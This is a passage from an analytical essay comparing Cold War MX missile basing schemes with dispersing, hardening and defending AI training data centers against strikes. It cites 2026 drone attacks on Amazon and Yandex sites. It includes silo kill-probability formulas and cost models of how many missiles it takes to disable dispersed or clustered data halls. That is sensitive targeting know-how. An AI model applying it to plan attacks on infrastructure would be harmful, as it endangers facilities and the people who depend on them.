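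Hiding a workload could work even under that assumption, which is the best argument for trying it. Commercial secrecy already has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates the site's chips (199,000 H100-equivalents), power (237 megawatts) and cost ($9 billion), but marks its user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". AI developers often rent capacity from cloud companies on terms that neither side discloses. A preventive attacker would also need to know which of a developer's many runs mattered and when it was under way. Outside analysts have trouble with much simpler questions. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that two leading trackers disagree about which campus first reached one gigawatt, with Epoch AI choosing an Amazon site in Indiana that the other ranks fourth.

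A foreign intelligence service has better sources than these analysts. Engineers have to know where a run is to keep it going. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a company could automate AI research unnoticed, lists two common objections that apply here: leaks become more likely as more people know, and foreign agencies would probably find out anyway. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how governments could look for covert projects by tracking hiring and chip rentals, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, and a rival could use some of the same methods.

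Spies may also get inside the buildings or the networks. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered one such warning in 2025. Shah and Feldman (2026) describe American and Chinese companies renting space in the same data centers, where an attacker could walk in and plant a device. Moving the training run, like reshuffling the missiles, would make a single leak out of date, but an intruder who stayed in the company's systems would see where it went. The run's location would need to stay secret for only weeks or months, compared with many years for the MX, but it would be exposed to far more people and computers.

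Investors also make it harder to keep the purpose of these sites secret. A company that raises tens of billions of dollars has to tell its lenders and shareholders what they are paying for. An empty building or an idle reserve would be hard to justify without explaining its purpose, and the explanation would spread the secret. Some of the money also comes from abroad. Brookings notes that Gulf investors have put sovereign wealth into AI infrastructure. A government could pay for the extra sites itself and classify what they do, but the special funding and security might then make them stand out.

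Hiding training among sites that serve the public also gives an attacker a reason to strike all of them. The MX shelters were meant to draw fire in the desert, but people depend on working data centers. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, two of which handled both everyday cloud services and AI. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating cities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The following week Ukraine hit a Sberbank data center that was still under construction, so even a building with no users may draw an attack.

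Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted Amazon's site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. If a company deliberately mixed strategically important AI training with its customers' banking and email, attackers could make that argument about every site it owned. Keeping training in separate buildings would be safer for those customers, but it would show attackers which buildings to target.

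## The cost of adding a site against the cost of attacking it

An opponent can counter more shelters with more warheads, and more data centers with more missiles or drones. Dispersal is therefore worth its cost only if the defender can afford to keep adding targets for as long as the attacker keeps adding weapons. Missile analysts assessed this using the cost-exchange ratio and the price to attack.

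The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost of offsetting an added weapon divided by the attacker's cost of adding it. If a new warhead costs the Soviet Union $8 million and the United States can cancel its effect for $4 million, the ratio is 0.5. When the ratio is above 1, the defender must spend more than the attacker to keep up. This measure suits a race in which both sides can keep building. The price to attack, which counts warheads instead of money, is more useful when a treaty fixes how many weapons each side has.

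### What more Soviet warheads would have cost the United States

In 1979 Soule and Davison used an Air Force cost model to estimate what it would cost to have 1,000 MX warheads survive a Soviet attack. They assumed the missiles would be kept in vertical shelters. Their totals, in 1980 dollars, cover development, construction and 12.5 years of operation, but leave out the nuclear warheads, whose cost was classified.

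| Soviet missile force | Soviet warheads | Shelters | MX missiles | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced by a future treaty | 3,900 | 3,200 | 250 | $27 billion |
| No response to the shelters | 5,928 | 5,500 | 310 | $35 billion |
| New ten-warhead missile, within SALT II | 8,200 | 7,700 | 360 | $41 billion |
| Same number of missiles, more but smaller warheads | 15,000 | 13,800 | 420 | $48 billion |
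| More missiles, with more but smaller warheads | 23,000 | 21,000 | 520 | $63 billion |

If the Soviet arsenal grew from 5,928 warheads to 8,200, the shelter system would cost $6.5 billion more before rounding, or about $2.9 million for each added warhead. Nearly all of that would pay for 2,200 more shelters at $2.6 million each, and the 50 extra missiles would cost less than $1 billion. Over the whole range up to 23,000 warheads, the average cost per added warhead falls to about $1.6 million. Smaller Soviet warheads would let the Air Force place the added shelters 4,000 feet apart instead of 7,000, which would shorten the roads and cut the cost of a shelter to $1.8 million.

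Soule and Davison estimated that a large warhead cost the Soviets up to $8 million, including its share of a new missile. They drew on a 1974 estimate by James Schlesinger, then defense secretary, that 1,000 six-warhead SS-19 missiles would cost about $30 billion, or $47 billion in 1980 dollars. At $8 million per warhead, the cost-exchange ratio is 2.9/8, or about 0.36. Even if Schlesinger's figure was twice the true cost, the ratio would be about 0.7, still in the defender's favor.

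The Soviets could have spent less by dividing the payload of their existing missiles among more warheads. They would have had to develop, test and produce the new warheads, but not buy new missiles to carry them. The United States would have spent $1.4 million to $1.8 million to offset each small warhead. The Air Force believed that the Soviets would still pay more than that. Soule and Davison concluded more cautiously that Soviet costs appeared "similar to or greater than" American ones.

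The 1979 figures don't support Reagan's claim that adding missiles would cost the Soviets no more than adding shelters would cost the United States, at least for large warheads. The figures are less conclusive for small warheads. Later estimates were less favorable to the shelters. GAO reported in 1981 that the Air Force had given Congress four ways to meet a moderate Soviet buildup without a treaty, which would add $13 billion to $31 billion to the cost of the MX, in 1980 dollars.

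A favorable ratio also doesn't mean the attacker will give up. Soule and Davison pointed out that the Soviets had probably spent more on air defense than the United States had spent on getting its bombers past it. Soviet missile factories were already running, and Moscow might have thought the ability to destroy American ICBMs was worth spending heavily on. An agreement could have saved more money than winning the race. Cutting the Soviet force from 5,928 warheads to 3,900 would have saved the United States $8 billion, or about $4 million for each warhead removed.

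### Why the first survivors cost the most

Assuming the Soviet force did not grow, a system that left 500 surviving warheads would have cost $30.9 billion, or $62 million per survivor. The next 500 would have added only $3.8 billion, less than $8 million each, and the 500 after that $3.1 billion. The first 500 cost so much more partly because development took $7.1 billion whatever the size of the system, but mainly because the United States had to build enough shelters to use up the Soviet warheads before many missiles could survive.

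Adding empty shelters was cost-effective only when there were enough missiles to hide among them. Soule and Davison also priced a system that used 550 existing Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, instead of the MX. A system designed for 500 surviving warheads would have cost $19.6 billion, much less than with the MX. One designed for 1,000 would have cost as much as an MX system designed for 500. For 1,500, the cost jumped to $109 billion, because more than 90 percent of the missiles' 1,650 warheads would have had to survive, which would have required a vast number of empty shelters.

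A margin for error was expensive too. The 5,500-shelter system had only about 1,000 more shelters than the Soviets had warheads to use against it. If the Soviets had secretly kept about 1,000 more warheads on stockpiled missiles and found a way to launch them, half as many American missiles would have survived. Doubling the shelters to 11,000 would have offset 4,500 extra Soviet warheads, but it would have cost up to $14 billion, or about $10 billion with closer spacing. The United States would have paid this whether or not the extra warheads existed. The cost-exchange ratio doesn't account for this expense, because it is based on the assumption that the attacker has to buy a weapon before the defender has to respond.

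### When missile defense would have been cheaper

The United States could also have used interceptors to respond to a Soviet buildup. Because it would know which shelters held missiles, it could defend only those and let the other warheads hit empty shelters. Analysts called this preferential defense.

Soule and Davison gave a small example. Suppose two missiles are hidden among 40 shelters and the Soviets have 20 reliable warheads, so on average one missile survives. The Soviets then add 20 warheads. To keep an average of one surviving missile, the United States could build 40 more shelters for about $100 million, or install two interceptors, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping a warhead. With the interceptors, 40 warheads would arrive, but the interceptors would engage only the two aimed at occupied shelters, so on average one missile would still survive.

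The Army was developing such a system, called low-altitude defense (LoAD). Each MX missile would have its own unit with a radar, a data processor and nuclear-armed interceptors. GAO's *Potential of the LoAD Ballistic Missile Defense System* found that, against a large Soviet buildup, LoAD's cost would have to rise by 167 percent before adding missiles and shelters became more cost-effective. But GAO warned that the Army was designing LoAD for a milder threat than some intelligence assessments projected. The Army had spent over $7 billion on an earlier system, Safeguard, before shutting it down because of its high cost and doubts that it would work. Deploying LoAD would also have meant changing or leaving the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

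The advantage of interceptors depended on the size of the attack, according to calculations in *MX Missile Basing and ABM Defenses* (Bracken, 1982), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon. Bracken first assumed that both countries had the same small force. To have about 1,000 warheads survive, each could buy 150 missiles and 3,450 shelters for $25.3 billion. Using interceptors saved no money, since 115 missiles, 1,610 shelters and 230 interceptors cost $26.4 billion.

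Bracken then assumed a Soviet force of 6,500 warheads, close to its actual size. Putting 200 missiles in 4,600 undefended shelters would have cost $30.5 billion, and 268 American warheads would have survived. Putting the same missiles in 2,000 silos with 800 interceptors would have cost roughly $32 billion, and about 970 warheads would have survived. Interceptors became the better buy once Soviet warheads outnumbered the shelters. Bracken assumed that each interceptor had a 70 percent chance of destroying a warhead, that the Soviets could not target the interceptors themselves, and that the missiles' locations stayed secret. If the Soviets had known which silos held missiles, they could have sent far more warheads at each one than its interceptors could handle.

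### Counting warheads instead of dollars

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating large cuts in their arsenals, and the number of warheads each side could spare for an attack mattered more than the cost of building them. In *The ICBM Basing Question*, Hobson (1991) compared basing modes by the number of warheads needed to attack them. For silos, he assumed that the attacker would use two warheads against each missile, that each warhead would have an 80 percent chance of working, and that warheads would be as accurate as he expected them to be by the mid-1990s.

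For an MX with ten warheads, an attacker again had to use 0.2 warheads for each warhead destroyed. The figure was 0.7 for the three-warhead Minuteman III and 2.1 for a single-warhead missile. Removing warheads from a missile could therefore make it a much less attractive target without any new construction.

Hobson calculated a price of 11 attacking warheads per warhead destroyed for "multiple silos", a more compact version of the MX shelters. Missiles carrying 500 warheads in total would move secretly among 2,500 silos, each able to withstand about 10,000 pounds per square inch. The attacker would have to target every silo. Sending two warheads to each would take 5,000, more than the 4,900 that Hobson expected each country to have on its ballistic missiles after the cuts. Sending only one to each would lower the price to about 7. If the attacker learned which silos held the missiles, the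 price would fall to about 2 for single-warhead missiles and about 0.2 for ten-warhead ones.

These results depend on a limit on the attacker's arsenal. A large enough attack can destroy land-based missiles however they are based, so Hobson argued that neither country could make its ICBMs secure without a formal or tacit agreement with the other. No comparable treaty limits the drones and conventional missiles that could hit a data center. The cost-exchange ratio is therefore the more useful of the two measures for AI compute.

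### A cost model for AI training

The $38 billion per gigawatt used earlier for a data center is at the lower end of recent estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the cost at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects a one-gigawatt site using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site's 3,557 racks would cost about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total.

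In all three estimates, a little over two-thirds of the money goes into computing equipment. For the MX, most of the money was for basing rather than missiles. Soule and Davison expected the Air Force to spend $22.2 billion on building the system after development, with $17 billion going to basing and $5.2 billion to missiles.

A simple model shows what this does to the economics of dispersal. Suppose a training run worth V uses a fixed number of chips, split equally among n sites. Each site after the first adds a fixed cost f for duplicated land, substations, fiber, security and staff. A successful strike is one that disables a site, and it costs the attacker s. Then:

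loss per successful strike = V/n

cost of splitting the project = (n − 1) × f

Let V be $38 billion, the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity, excluding the value of the finished model. The other numbers are illustrative assumptions. Let f be $100 million, and suppose that ten cruise missiles costing $2 million each must get through to disable a site. If defenses stop half the missiles launched, the attacker has to launch 20, so s is $40 million.

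| Sites | Cost of splitting | Loss per successful strike | Loss divided by cost of strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $38 billion | 950 |
| 10 | $0.9 billion | $3.8 billion | 95 |
| 100 | $9.9 billion | $380 million | 9.5 |
| 950 | $95 billion | $40 million | 1 |

Splitting the project among ten sites cuts the damage from one strike by 90 percent and adds only about 2 percent to the project's cost, which is a good bargain for a company worried about a single strike. But each strike still does damage worth 95 times what the strike costs. To make the two equal, the company would need 950 sites of about one megawatt each, and the splitting alone would cost more than twice as much as the project itself.

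The best number of sites depends on how many strikes the company expects. If it expects K successful strikes and has n sites, with n greater than K, its total cost is K × V/n for the damage plus (n − 1) × f for the splitting. This total is lowest when n is about √(K × V/f). For three strikes, the best number is 34 sites, with a total cost of $6.7 billion, compared with $12.3 billion for ten sites. If the company thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of such an attack, the best number drops to about 11. An attacker willing to spend $2 billion could make 50 successful strikes. The best number would then be 138 sites, and the company would still lose or spend $27.5 billion.

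As with the missile shelters, dispersal gives little protection until there are more sites than the attacker can hit. The largest AI projects instead concentrate compute in a few sites. Quartz (2026) reported that five data centers of a gigawatt or more were due to come online in 2026, each run by a different company.

### How many sites the attacker has to hit

An attacker trying to stop a training run cares less about the damage per strike than about how many sites it must disable. If the run can continue until half of the sites are disabled, each added site makes the attacker pay for half a strike more, and the cost-exchange ratio is f divided by half of s. If the run can continue on any surviving site, each added site makes the attacker pay for a whole extra strike. The table keeps f at $100 million and varies the share of missiles that defenses stop.

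| Missiles intercepted | Cost of a successful strike | Ratio if losing half the sites stops the run | Ratio if only losing every site stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | 10 | 5 |
| 50 percent | $40 million | 5 | 2.5 |
| 90 percent | $200 million | 1 | 0.5 |

Adding a site costs less than attacking it only in the bottom right corner of the table, where the ratio of 0.5 is still worse than the 0.36 for the MX shelters. The table also omits the high costs of burying the sites and achieving 90 percent interception at every one. Cheap drones would make the ratio worse for the defender. If ten drones at $50,000 each could do the same damage as ten cruise missiles, a successful strike would cost only $5 million even with 90 percent interception, and the defender's most favorable ratio would rise to 20.

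Dispersal makes a training run easier to stop if losing any one site ends the run for good. The attacker then needs only one successful strike, however many sites there are, and can choose the least protected. Developers can avoid this by keeping checkpoints at several sites and arranging for the remaining chips to take over the work.

If the surviving sites can continue the run, dispersal looks much better when measured in time. Suppose a run has 60 days left on ten sites and an attacker disables three. The other seven need about 86 days to finish, so the attacker has spent $120 million to delay the run by 26 days, plus the time needed to redo any work lost since the last checkpoint. Had all the chips been at one site, a single $40 million strike could have stopped the run until the company found or built another site, and the largest take almost two years to build. For a project in a close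 race, that difference could easily justify spending $900 million to split the run across sites, even though the cost-exchange ratio is poor.

These figures leave out any loss of speed from training across several sites. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including the yearly share of its construction and equipment costs. If splitting the training run made it 10 percent less efficient, the company would waste about $850 million a year, almost as much as the one-time cost of the nine extra sites.

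### Shelters full of chips

The shelters did better in these comparisons because most of them were empty. In Soule and Davison's system, a destroyed shelter would have cost the United States about $3 million, plus a one-in-eighteen chance of losing a $17 million missile. The average loss was therefore about $4 million, not counting the missile's nuclear warheads. The Soviets would have had to spend about $9.6 million on warheads to destroy that shelter, allowing for those that failed. In the ten-site example, the attacker spends $40 million and destroys $3.8 billion of buildings and chips.

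The gap is just as wide if a company adds a site with new chips instead of splitting up the ones it has. Another 100-megawatt site costs $3.8 billion, while the strike that would disable it costs $40 million. The company can reasonably argue that it was going to buy the chips anyway, so only the extra cost of putting them in a separate place should count as spending on protection. That is why f is the right figure for judging whether to disperse, but the chips would still cost just as much to replace after an attack. The MX shelters could absorb thousands of warheads without the United States losing much of value, which no affordable number of working data centers could do.

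### What restrains an attacker

The price of missiles may have little effect on whether a government attacks. A leader considering a strike on a nuclear-armed rival's data centers has to consider how the rival would respond, and the losses in a war would far exceed the price of any number of cruise missiles. Soule and Davison made a similar point about the Soviet threat to American silos, writing that Soviet leaders would face "great uncertainties and risks" that might stop them from trying.

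The attacks of 2026 are weak evidence against this view. Iran struck Amazon's sites and Ukraine struck Yandex's during wars already under way, so both had less to lose by provoking their opponents. A peacetime attack by one major power on another would be a much greater escalation.

If fear of retaliation is the main restraint on an attacker, dispersal could help even when adding a site costs more than attacking it, because the size of the attack required would matter more than its price. A government might hope to pass off one strike on a remote campus as a limited act. Ten strikes across several states would look like the start of a war, and the attacker would have to expect a response on the same scale.

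This protection is weaker when the attacker can hide its role. Sabotage or a cyberattack may leave the victim unsure whom to retaliate against, and an intruder who exploits a flaw in software shared by all the sites could stop the training run everywhere at once. The protection is also weaker for sites abroad. A company that spreads its training among several countries gives an attacker more targets, but its home government may be less willing to go to war over a data center in another country.

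## Superhard silos and the dense pack

A defender can make each target harder to destroy instead of adding more targets. After Reagan cancelled the shelters in 1981, the Pentagon studied "superhard" silos, meant to survive explosions that would crush a Minuteman silo. In November 1982 Reagan proposed building 100 of them so close together that incoming Soviet warheads would interfere with one another. Two weeks later the House of Representatives voted against paying for the missile.

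### Yield, accuracy and hardness

A nuclear explosion at ground level can destroy a silo in three ways. The blast presses on its lid and walls, a shock wave through the ground shakes the silo and its missile, and at very short range the crater breaks up the rock around the silo. The standard model, which Hobson set out in an appendix, treats the silo as destroyed if the warhead lands within a certain distance and as surviving if it lands farther away.

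The kill probability therefore depends on accuracy. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. Let y be the warhead's yield in megatons, CEP its accuracy in kilometers, and S the blast pressure, in atmospheres, that the silo can withstand. For a warhead that works:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^x, where x = 3.42 × y^(2/3) / (CEP² × S^(2/3))

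Halving the CEP makes x four times as large. To bring x back down, the defender has to make the silo eight times as strong, because 8^(2/3) is 4. Near a large explosion, pressure falls with the cube of distance, so making the silo eight times as strong only halves the distance at which it fails. An attacker who can't improve accuracy can get the same fourfold increase in x with eight times the yield.

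Hobson put the strength of Minuteman silos at 130 to 200 atmospheres, or roughly 1,900 to 2,900 pounds per square inch (psi). The table gives the kill probability of a single half-megaton warhead, a typical size for Soviet missiles of the time.

| Silo strength | CEP 200 meters | CEP 100 meters | CEP 50 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 atmospheres | 77% | 99.7% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,040 atmospheres (8 times as strong) | 30% | 77% | 99.7% |
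| 7,800 atmospheres (60 times as strong) | 9% | 32% | 79% |

Making the silo 60 times as strong cuts the kill probability from 77 percent to 9 percent. If the attacker then halves the CEP twice, the kill probability rises to 79 percent.

The table stops at 7,800 atmospheres because Hobson thought a stronger silo would be pointless. No silo survives inside the crater, and he estimated that the pressure at the crater's edge, in favorable ground, was about 7,800 atmospheres (115,000 psi). A bigger warhead digs a bigger crater but produces about the same pressure at the edge, so the limit depends on the ground.

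### How engineers raised their estimates

Military engineers thought they could get close to that limit. Sevin described research by the Air Force, the Army and the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons for the Pentagon. In the 1970s, simulated nuclear blasts against model silos showed that heavily reinforced concrete could bend a long way and still carry a load if the load was very brief.

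The researchers then found that peak pressure predicted damage poorly and that the early impulse, the pressure added up over the time it acts, mattered more. Calculations showed that very high pressures died away faster than engineers had assumed, so they delivered less impulse. The Mini Jade test confirmed this by setting off a small nuclear device on the floor of a large underground chamber. Other tests showed that dry, loose soil absorbed ground shock at shallow depths, which raised estimates of a silo's hardness about tenfold. Much of the improvement thus came from lower estimates of the load and from choosing the right soil rather than from stronger concrete.

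Craters also turned out to be smaller than the official handbook's estimates, which relied on large tests at Pacific atolls. Those tests had left wide, shallow craters. In 1984 and 1985 the US Geological Survey explored two of them, OAK and KOA, and found a small central crater inside each. Most of the surrounding depression had formed as the coral slowly settled. At OAK, more than a quarter of the crater's apparent volume had appeared over two months after the explosion. Dry desert soil would not settle this way. A smaller crater meant a silo could survive closer to the explosion, if it could withstand the higher pressure there.

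Based on this work, supporters of superhardening claimed a 50- to 100-fold gain in hardness over Minuteman silos. For a silo that withstands 130 atmospheres, a 100-fold gain would exceed Hobson's limit. The engineers tested a large superhard silo, full size for the small single-warhead missile and five-eighths size for the MX, using conventional explosives to imitate the blast and ground shock. In 1991, Hobson still thought it "not at all clear" that such strengths were achievable.

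### Would accuracy have won?

Critics compared the contest to chess, arguing that however hard the United States made its silos, the Soviets would improve their missiles' accuracy until they had checkmate. Supporters compared it to a game of chicken, arguing that the Soviets would have to invest in new technology, accept a missile force they did not want, and still be unsure whether an attack would work. Sevin, who tells the story from the engineers' side, concedes that the accuracy argument prevailed.

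The formula supports the critics, but the accuracy in the last column of the table was hard to achieve. Hobson put the limit for ordinary guidance, which steers a missile only while its engines burn, at a CEP of about 75 meters. The MX achieved about 100 meters. To do better, a warhead would have to steer itself as it came down. The American Pershing II, a medium-range missile, had such a warhead, with a CEP of about 40 meters, but the warhead was so heavy that a Minuteman III could not have carried even one to intercontinental range.

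The Soviets could have used a bigger warhead instead. Hobson calculated that a 20-megaton warhead with a CEP of 100 meters would destroy a superhard silo 98 percent of the time. But an SS-18 could carry only one warhead of that size in place of ten smaller ones. Firing two at each of 100 silos would have taken 200 of the 308 SS-18s the Soviets had in 1990. They would have given up 2,000 smaller warheads to destroy about 950 American ones.

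Earth-penetrating warheads, which explode below the surface, would probably have been a cheaper way for the Soviets to destroy superhard silos. Hobson estimated that a half-megaton penetrator would do as much damage to one as a four-megaton explosion at the surface, giving it a kill probability of 79 percent at 100 meters. It would weigh two or three times as much as an ordinary warhead. If weight were the only limit, an SS-18 could carry three to five of them, and 40 to 70 missiles could aim two at every silo. Superhard silos would therefore have protected American missiles while the Soviets developed and deployed such a warhead, but probably not after that.

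The attacker's uncertainty gave supporters a better argument. Wooster estimated that if the designer of a deep tunnel expected it to survive 100 megatons at one point, a cautious attacker would think it needed to use 800. But ordinary silos already benefited from the same caution. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a later reassessment of the Soviet threat, argues that the outcome of an attack on ordinary silos was too uncertain to give the Soviets much political leverage.

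### Packing the silos together

The dense pack, officially "closely spaced basing", relied on fratricide as well as hardness. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983), the 100 silos would be about 1,800 feet apart in a strip 14 miles long and a mile wide. The administration put the cost at $26.4 billion, compared with $40 billion to $50 billion for the shelters.

The first Soviet warheads to explode would fill the air with dust, gravel, heat and radiation, which would stop those close behind, as Newsweek's *The Battle Over the MX* (1982) explained. The strip of silos ran north to south and Soviet warheads would come from the north, so debris over its northern end would lie in the path of warheads aimed farther south. To avoid this, the Soviets would have to "walk" the explosions from south to north, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. Warheads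 that followed one another too quickly would destroy each other, but if the Soviets waited for the air to clear, the surviving MX missiles could take off between waves.

Like the shelters, the silos had to be far enough apart to keep one warhead from destroying two, so close spacing would have helped the attacker if the silos were too weak. Hobson's figures imply that a 25-megaton explosion in favorable ground would leave a crater about 1,800 feet across, the same as the planned spacing. Silos near his limit of 115,000 psi could just about stand that close together. But the magazine gave the planned silos' hardness as only about 5,000 psi against a ground-level explosion, and up to 130,000 psi against one overhead. By Hobson's formula, a 5,000-psi silo would survive a direct hit on its neighbor only if the warhead was smaller than about nine megatons.

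Critics proposed several ways to defeat the plan. The simplest was to explode all the warheads at once, before any could interfere with another. Air Force experts said this would take 100 warheads of 25 megatons each, one for every silo. Kosta Tsipis, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Newsweek that fewer than 60 could destroy 90 percent of the missiles, using readily available timing devices. At that rate, each warhead would destroy at least one and a half silos on average. A Defense Intelligence Agency panel, however, did not expect the Soviets to achieve the necessary timing precision in the foreseeable future.

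The Soviets might also have attacked the silos with penetrating warheads. CIA's *Background Material on MX* lists a September 1982 memorandum on how long they would need to develop one that could burrow deep and steer accurately, so analysts were studying the problem two months before Reagan announced the plan.

The Soviets might also keep the MX missiles from taking off, because the clouds that stopped incoming warheads would block outgoing missiles too. Supporters answered that even if this lasted for hours, the United States could retaliate from its submarines. Critics replied that the country could already do that without spending $26 billion.

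Nobody could settle these disputes by experiment. Zwart noted in *Modernizing Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1986) that the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests made it impossible to prove that fratricide would work. The silos' hardness was also unproven in 1982, since the crater surveys and some of the largest simulations came two or three years later. Charles Townes, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist whose panel had recommended pursuing the idea, privately warned the Pentagon not to underestimate the difficulty of building superhard silos by 1986.

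### The Joint Chiefs and the House vote

Reagan called the dense pack "the option with the least warts", according to Magnuson's Time magazine report *Dense Pack Gets Blasted*. On 7 December 1982 the House voted 245 to 176 to remove $988 million for producing the MX. Fifty Republicans voted against the president, and only 38 Democrats supported him. Zwart cites a claim that neither house had rejected a president's request for a major weapon since the Second World War.

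In remarks published by the Reagan Library (1982), Reagan complained that members had confused two questions, since the money was for building the missile, not for its basing mode. But doubts about the basing mode clearly influenced the vote. In Magnuson's account, the most effective speech came from Charles Bennett, a Florida Democrat known for supporting defense spending, who said the dense pack would be useless by the time it was ready. The next day the House refused to cut $3.9 billion for the B-1 bomber, so it had not turned against new nuclear weapons in general.

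The military was divided too. After the House vote, Senator Sam Nunn asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether all the chiefs supported the plan. Vessey admitted that three of the five did not. The heads of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps wanted more technical evidence that the missiles would survive a first strike. Vessey and the Air Force chief, Charles Gabriel, supported it. By the end of the week Reagan had agreed to postpone the basing decision indefinitely, and in January the Scowcroft Commission took up the problem.

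### Why a campus gains no such protection

A large AI campus is laid out like the dense pack, with many valuable buildings in a small area. But conventional weapons don't interfere with one another the way nuclear warheads do. Blast distances grow with the cube root of the explosive energy. A warhead with half a ton of explosive has a millionth of the energy of a half-megaton one, so its blast reaches only about a hundredth as far. The equivalent of the 1,800 feet between silos would therefore be 18 feet. Missiles aimed at separate data halls would seldom disturb each other, and smoke from the first explosions would do little to stop later missiles.

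The attacker would also be under less time pressure against data halls than against missiles. A pause between waves gave surviving MX missiles a chance to launch, but a data hall can't leave. An attacker could inspect the damage and return the next day, if it was willing to face stronger defenses and the risk of retaliation. Placing halls close together may even add to the damage, since halls that share a power supply can all lose power at once. For missiles, Wooster advised against concentrating valuable equipment in one place, however deep it was.

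Placing halls close together makes them easier to protect in other ways. One fence, one guard force and one air defense system can cover the whole campus. Suppose a project has ten halls and 100 interceptors. Each interceptor stops one missile, and ten missiles must get through to disable a hall. If the halls are at ten separate sites with ten interceptors each, an attacker can disable one hall with 20 missiles. If they share a campus, all 100 interceptors can defend whichever hall is under attack, so the attacker needs 110. Disabling all ten halls takes 200 missiles in either case. A compact campus is much better protected against a small raid, but it has no such advantage against an attack large enough to exhaust its interceptors.

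## Hardening and defending data centers

Nobody ever attacked a superhard silo, so arguments about its strength rested on calculations and simulated blasts. The evidence for data centers is more direct. In 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud sites in the Gulf, and Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centers. These were all commercial sites, and neither company had planned for losing several at once. The strikes therefore reveal little about how a hardened site would fare, but they show how long an ordinary one can stay out of service and how much its backups can save.

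### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

In early March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. According to an Amazon notice quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted power to the equipment, and in some cases firefighting caused water damage. Drones struck Amazon's Bahrain sites again in April, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026).

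Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers. Customers can keep copies of their data in several zones so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't stop their service. The Emirati region has three zones. On 15 September, six months after the first strikes, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data stored only in one of those zones, or only in Bahrain. It had not finished recovering data in the other two Emirati zones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*.

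By then most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Amazon was replacing the damaged infrastructure but had not said when service would return. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since the company plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026.

Amazon confirmed this damage. The Revolutionary Guards' claim that the company was supporting the American military is weak evidence of what the buildings were used for. Vogt and Kollars add in their Modern War Institute article that an attack a month later damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai.

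### Yandex's sites in Russia

Ukraine described its strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. The Moscow Times reported in *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) that drones started a fire on 8 October at Yandex's site in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and that the company suspended operations there. Yandex moved work to its other sites but warned cloud customers they might not be able to add capacity. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70 percent of normal.

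The next day drones disabled several sections of the data center in Kaluga. Yandex had called it the company's most powerful in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). On 11 October a third strike halted a site near Vladimir. In four days Ukraine had hit three of Yandex's six major data centers. The outages reached beyond the company's own products. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reported problems with glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes and taxi orders in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan.

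Yandex restored its services faster than Amazon did in the Gulf. The main functions of every Yandex service were working again by 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). In November the company announced that it had restored 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and permanently lost the other 2.84 percent. The lost data could amount to about 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Experts consulted by the business daily Kommersant estimate that replacing the damaged equipment will take about six months.

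Some early accounts of the strikes' effects did not hold up. President Zelensky said that social media had become less hateful because there were fewer Russian bots, and some security experts found that bot traffic had fallen by about half, but others soon disputed the claim. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicted that the strikes would set back Russian AI, because the data centers that Ukraine hit held Yandex's three supercomputers, whose Nvidia A100 chips Russia could not easily replace. The data centers stopped working or lost whole sections, but the three supercomputers, the most valuable AI equipment in them, were undamaged, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026), and Yandex moved them to a new location.

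### Why the backups failed together

Cloud companies plan mainly for accidents, which seldom disable two separate sites at once. Suppose each data center has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in any year. If fires at different sites are independent, the chance of losing three particular sites in the same year is one in a billion. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a war in which an enemy destroys all three. The chance of losing them together is then at least 1 percent, about ten million times higher. Better fire protection would hardly change it, because almost all of the risk comes from the war.

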